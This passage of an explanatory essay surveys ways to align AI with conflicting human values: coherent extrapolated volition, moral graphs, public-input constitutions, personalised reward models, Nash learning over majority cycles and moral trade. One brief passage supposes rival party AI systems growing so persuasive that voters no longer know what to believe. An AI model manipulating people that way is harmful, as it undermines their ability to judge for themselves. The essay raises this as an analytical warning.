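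The degree of agreement here depends on how many people share a wish and how strongly and clearly they hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. It would also be more cautious about wishes that people's present selves couldn't understand. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecake we already have.

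Yudkowsky didn't assume that people would agree about everything, and he thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying moral theory. Where people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave options open. If it couldn't predict them well enough, it would shut down safely. So if values don't converge, the intended result is an AI that does very little. That is much better than a disaster, but it isn't neutral, because if the idealised versions of Nadia and Tom still disagree about kidneys, the present law stays in place, which suits whichever of them it favours.

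Yudkowsky worried more about people who converge in separate blocs. Perhaps 80% of humanity would converge on selfish values and 20% on kinder ones, and the 80% would vote to exclude the rest. He called this a real possibility, but he refused to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He would allow only a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and approve it or switch the AI off. This might prevent a catastrophe, though people who disagree about values will also disagree about who should be the judge.

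Even without a list of rights, the programmers' choices matter because they have to decide how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these questions of method free parameters.

Nobody has built such a system. Yudkowsky declared parts of the essay obsolete within days of writing it, because he had confused a first step, asking humanity what it wants, with a description of a good world to live in. He then moved his rules about degrees of agreement to that description. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems the great difficulty of building it and the possibility that human values do not converge.

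### Agreeing on which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, interviewed actual people instead of predicting idealised ones. They wanted a record of people's values that anyone could inspect, which they called a *moral graph*. They built it as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one of them, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
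2. A language model interviews the participant about what should matter in the answer. If he offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices he has made himself and what he paid attention to. It summarises the result on a "values card".
3. The language model writes stories about people who move from one card's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, either by seeing what had really mattered in the old value or by balancing it with something else.
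4. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation.
5. To find the wisest values, they use PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows lead to.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose a question about abortion, a boy who wouldn't do his homework, or the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's position in the graph was fair, including when others had judged a different value wiser.

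One result suggests an advantage over voting. Among women who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count, although nobody had given these women extra weight. This is only one value on one question, but it shows how a group might recognise experience that most of its members lack.

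The study is much weaker evidence that people's values converge, because the interview partly replaces the disputed question with one about how to advise someone. Klingefjord and colleagues think most conflicts of value are illusory, often because one side has put forward a slogan rather than a value. A man who believes that abortion is murder may also think the girl should talk to someone older and wiser, and a defender of abortion rights may agree. Their agreement is useful for a chatbot that has to advise her, but they still disagree about whether she may have the abortion, and the graph cannot represent that disagreement.

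The stories in the third step may also have produced some of the agreement. The language model wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers accept that a convincing story might sway people. They could check by showing some participants a story in which the person goes from the "wiser" value back to the old one. If a majority also thought that this person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

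The researchers found only one small cycle in the graph, meaning a set of values in which following the arrows leads back to the start. They took this as a sign of coherence. But 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and the graph connects at most 100 of them. Drawing 100 arrows between random pairs, each in a random direction, would produce about one cycle of three or four values on average. The real comparisons weren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but a graph this sparse was unlikely to contain many small cycles.

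The researchers left out about 4% of the conflicts because they couldn't resolve them. We would expect any permanent disagreements to be among these. For cycles, they suggest using separate models for different people or taking a vote, so the method needs a fallback in those cases. As of 2024 they hadn't trained a model on a moral graph, though they were working on one with a larger graph. They also didn't know whether the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

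### Agreeing on how to set the rules

Public-input projects require less agreement. In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses the list to judge which of two answers is better, so the company needs fewer human annotators. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write such a list. Participants proposed principles on the website Polis and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers favoured principles that had support from groups who otherwise voted differently. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics.

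So public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. But the participants may have agreed mainly on wording. Klingefjord and colleagues quote some of the resulting principles, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." Nadia and Tom could both vote for the first, but the language model that applies it would still have to decide whether helping someone sell a kidney is right, which nobody voted on. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict.

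Klingefjord and colleagues ran the Polis process two more times, with samples equivalent to their own, and their participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy. But the researchers were testing their own method, and people may simply enjoy being interviewed about what matters to them. Participants can also find a process fair without having settled their disagreements.

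In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the rules it wants its models to follow. People mostly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with. Because OpenAI decided which changes to accept, the participants were, in Coyne's terms, giving evidence of public opinion rather than exercising authority.

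If the participants had authority, the losing side would need a reason to accept the result. Coyne mentions one common answer, that losers have a better reason to comply with a majority vote when there are many votes on different issues, because they can expect to win some of the others. This works well if Nadia loses on kidneys and wins on drug trials, but badly for a religious minority that is outvoted on kidneys, abortion and euthanasia for the same underlying reason. Agreement on a procedure is therefore most fragile when the same difference in values divides people on many issues.

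In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that developers should align an AI system with principles that come out of a fair process, because people with different values all have claims on how the system treats them. They say a developer can't justify the system to everyone it affects just by showing that it does what its users intend, or that it is helpful, honest and harmless. Nadia and Tom could accept principles that came out of a fair process without ever agreeing about kidneys.

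But they would have to agree roughly on what makes a process fair. Nadia might want a larger say for the poor, who would do most of the selling, and Tom might want a larger say for patients on the waiting list. This is another disagreement about values, but it may be easier to settle, because both can see that they will sometimes be in the minority and will want fair treatment then. Someone who thinks God has already given the answer has less reason to let any process decide, however fair.

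### Giving each person a separate model

Developers can also allow more than one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by how they choose, and fit a reward model to each group. In the earlier kidney example, 55% of annotators ranked a ban first and 45% ranked it last. Two reward models with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 reproduce these votes exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can do. Developers could then show users both answers, let them choose between the models, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

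Another method skips the sorting and looks for a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled votes. The set it finds need not correspond to real groups. Suppose annotators compare answers A, B and C, and split evenly on every pair. Half might rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, which makes A everyone's second choice. The pooled votes would be the same in both cases, so developers who wanted a compromise would have to keep track of who made which choice.

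Personalised reward models are meant to predict what each individual wants. Few people make enough comparisons for a developer to train a separate model for each of them. Developers therefore usually assume that people differ only in how much weight they give to a limited set of factors, and estimate those weights from a handful of each person's choices. If the assumption is wrong, a person with unusual values gets a model that suits a more common type of person.

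Personal models can reduce disagreement over what people read, but may make other disagreements last longer. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. A man whose chatbot shares all his views is in a similar position to the Boulder liberals who heard mostly liberal arguments from one another.

Personal models can't settle conflicts over what a system may do to third parties. Suppose Tom's model helps him find a poor stranger who will sell a kidney, and Nadia's model refuses all such requests. Nadia's model matches her values perfectly, but it can't protect the stranger, which is what she wanted. If every model refused to help with sales, Tom would object that patients are dying for lack of a kidney. Both of them care about what other people's models do, as well as their own.

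Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of political campaigns in which every party has an AI system that faithfully tries to win votes for it. Competition could make these systems so persuasive that voters no longer know what to believe. Each party would have the system it asked for, but most people, including many of the parties' own supporters, would be worse off.

Yudkowsky considered an AI that gave every individual their own wish, and rejected it as a starting point for a related reason. Somebody would first have to decide who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes may affect another's. For example, they would have to decide whether someone with enough computing power may create conscious beings and torture them. Individuals acting separately couldn't revise these rules later, whereas a collective process could always choose to hand decisions over to individuals. A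 powerful collective might never do so, but he was right that letting everybody decide for themselves is a rule for everyone that people can disagree about.

### Randomising over a majority cycle

*Nash learning from human feedback* produces one chatbot for everybody without giving each answer a score. It looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time if both answered the same prompt and a randomly chosen annotator picked the better answer. In practice, developers approximate this by training a model against opponents made from its own earlier versions.

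The method matters most when majority preferences go round in a circle. Take the same three answers about kidneys, but suppose there are now three groups of annotators:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A (ban) | C (fund) | B (market) |
| 35% | C (fund) | B (market) | A (ban) |
| 25% | B (market) | A (ban) | C (fund) |

The third group distrusts the state and would rather have no sales than let the government buy organs. Everyone has a consistent ranking, but A beats C by 65 to 35, C beats B by 75 to 25, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one.

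A reward model has to break the circle somewhere. With these votes its scores would put C first, because it ranks answers by their average share of the vote. Nash learning instead gives A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A rival that always answered A would win exactly half its contests against this mixture:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.5

The first term covers the cases in which both chatbots answer A, which we count as a tie. The sum is also one half for a rival that always answers B or always answers C, so no rival can do better. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*. Each answer's share depends on how lopsided the vote is between the other two, so A gets the most because C's win over B is the largest of the three. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total share that the answer and its copies get, but adding near-copies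 can.

Nash learning also has the best possible guarantee of average value in the setting Gölz and colleagues studied. When β (how reliably people choose what they value more) is large, the best achievable average is at most about β/2 times what Nash learning achieves. Unlike the guarantee for ordinary reward learning, this guarantee still holds when developers limit how far the chatbot may drift from its earlier behaviour, as long as the chatbot is compared with others that drift no further.

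However, Nash learning preserves disagreement only when there is a cycle. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the method gives that answer every time. In the earlier example, which had no cycle, the chatbot would always recommend a ban, and 45% of annotators would get their last choice. The average can still be good, because it doesn't depend on whether the same people always lose.

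Randomising also suits some tasks better than others. If thousands of people ask for an opinion on kidney sales, a mixture of answers exposes them to several views. But a person who asks twice may reasonably be annoyed to hear that the law should forbid all sales and then that it should allow them. When a system has to act, it can't carry out half of a ban. A lottery could choose the action, but Nadia and Tom would have to accept the lottery, and each might think it absurd to settle a moral question by chance. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced the method in 2023, tested it on summarising text, where nobody is likely to object to the outcome on moral grounds.

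### Trading without agreeing

People who disagree about values can sometimes both gain by making a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss such *moral trade* in Forethought's essay. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think this makes the world better, and neither has changed their mind about what matters. Similarly, Tom could stop campaigning for a kidney market if Nadia helped him campaign for a law that made everyone an organ donor at death unless they opted out. More patients would get kidneys and no poor person would have to sell one, though Nadia and Tom would still disagree about whether selling is wrong.

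Moral trade is more a way for people, or the AI systems representing them, to bargain with one another than a way to train a reward model. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make it much more common, because tireless negotiators could find good deals and nobody could break the resulting contracts. This is speculative and untested. But moral trade would help some groups that can't bargain for themselves. If most people cared little about the welfare of conscious machines, and improving it were cheap, a minority who cared a great deal could pay to improve it.

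The gains from compromise are largest when people want different things that fit together. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mostly about wisdom could both support a society of blissful and wise people. The gains are smaller when people want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. Two believers who each want as much worship as possible for a different god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even though the two believers' values look much more alike.

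Threats are a more serious weakness. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her money, which she will spend on something he considers worthless. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future, if very bad things count for more than very good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, so they would tend to lose resources to people who make them.

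One remedy is a legal system that reliably prevents threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept one or that it would last. The sides may also disagree about what counts as a threat. Suppose Tom says he will open a kidney clinic unless Nadia's side pays for more dialysis machines. If people are entitled to buy and sell kidneys, Tom is offering to give up something he has a right to do in return for a fair price. If they aren't, he is threatening to harm the poor unless he gets his way. Nadia and Tom can trade without sharing the same values, but they need to agree on what each of them may do if the deal falls through, and they disagree about whether Tom may open the clinic.
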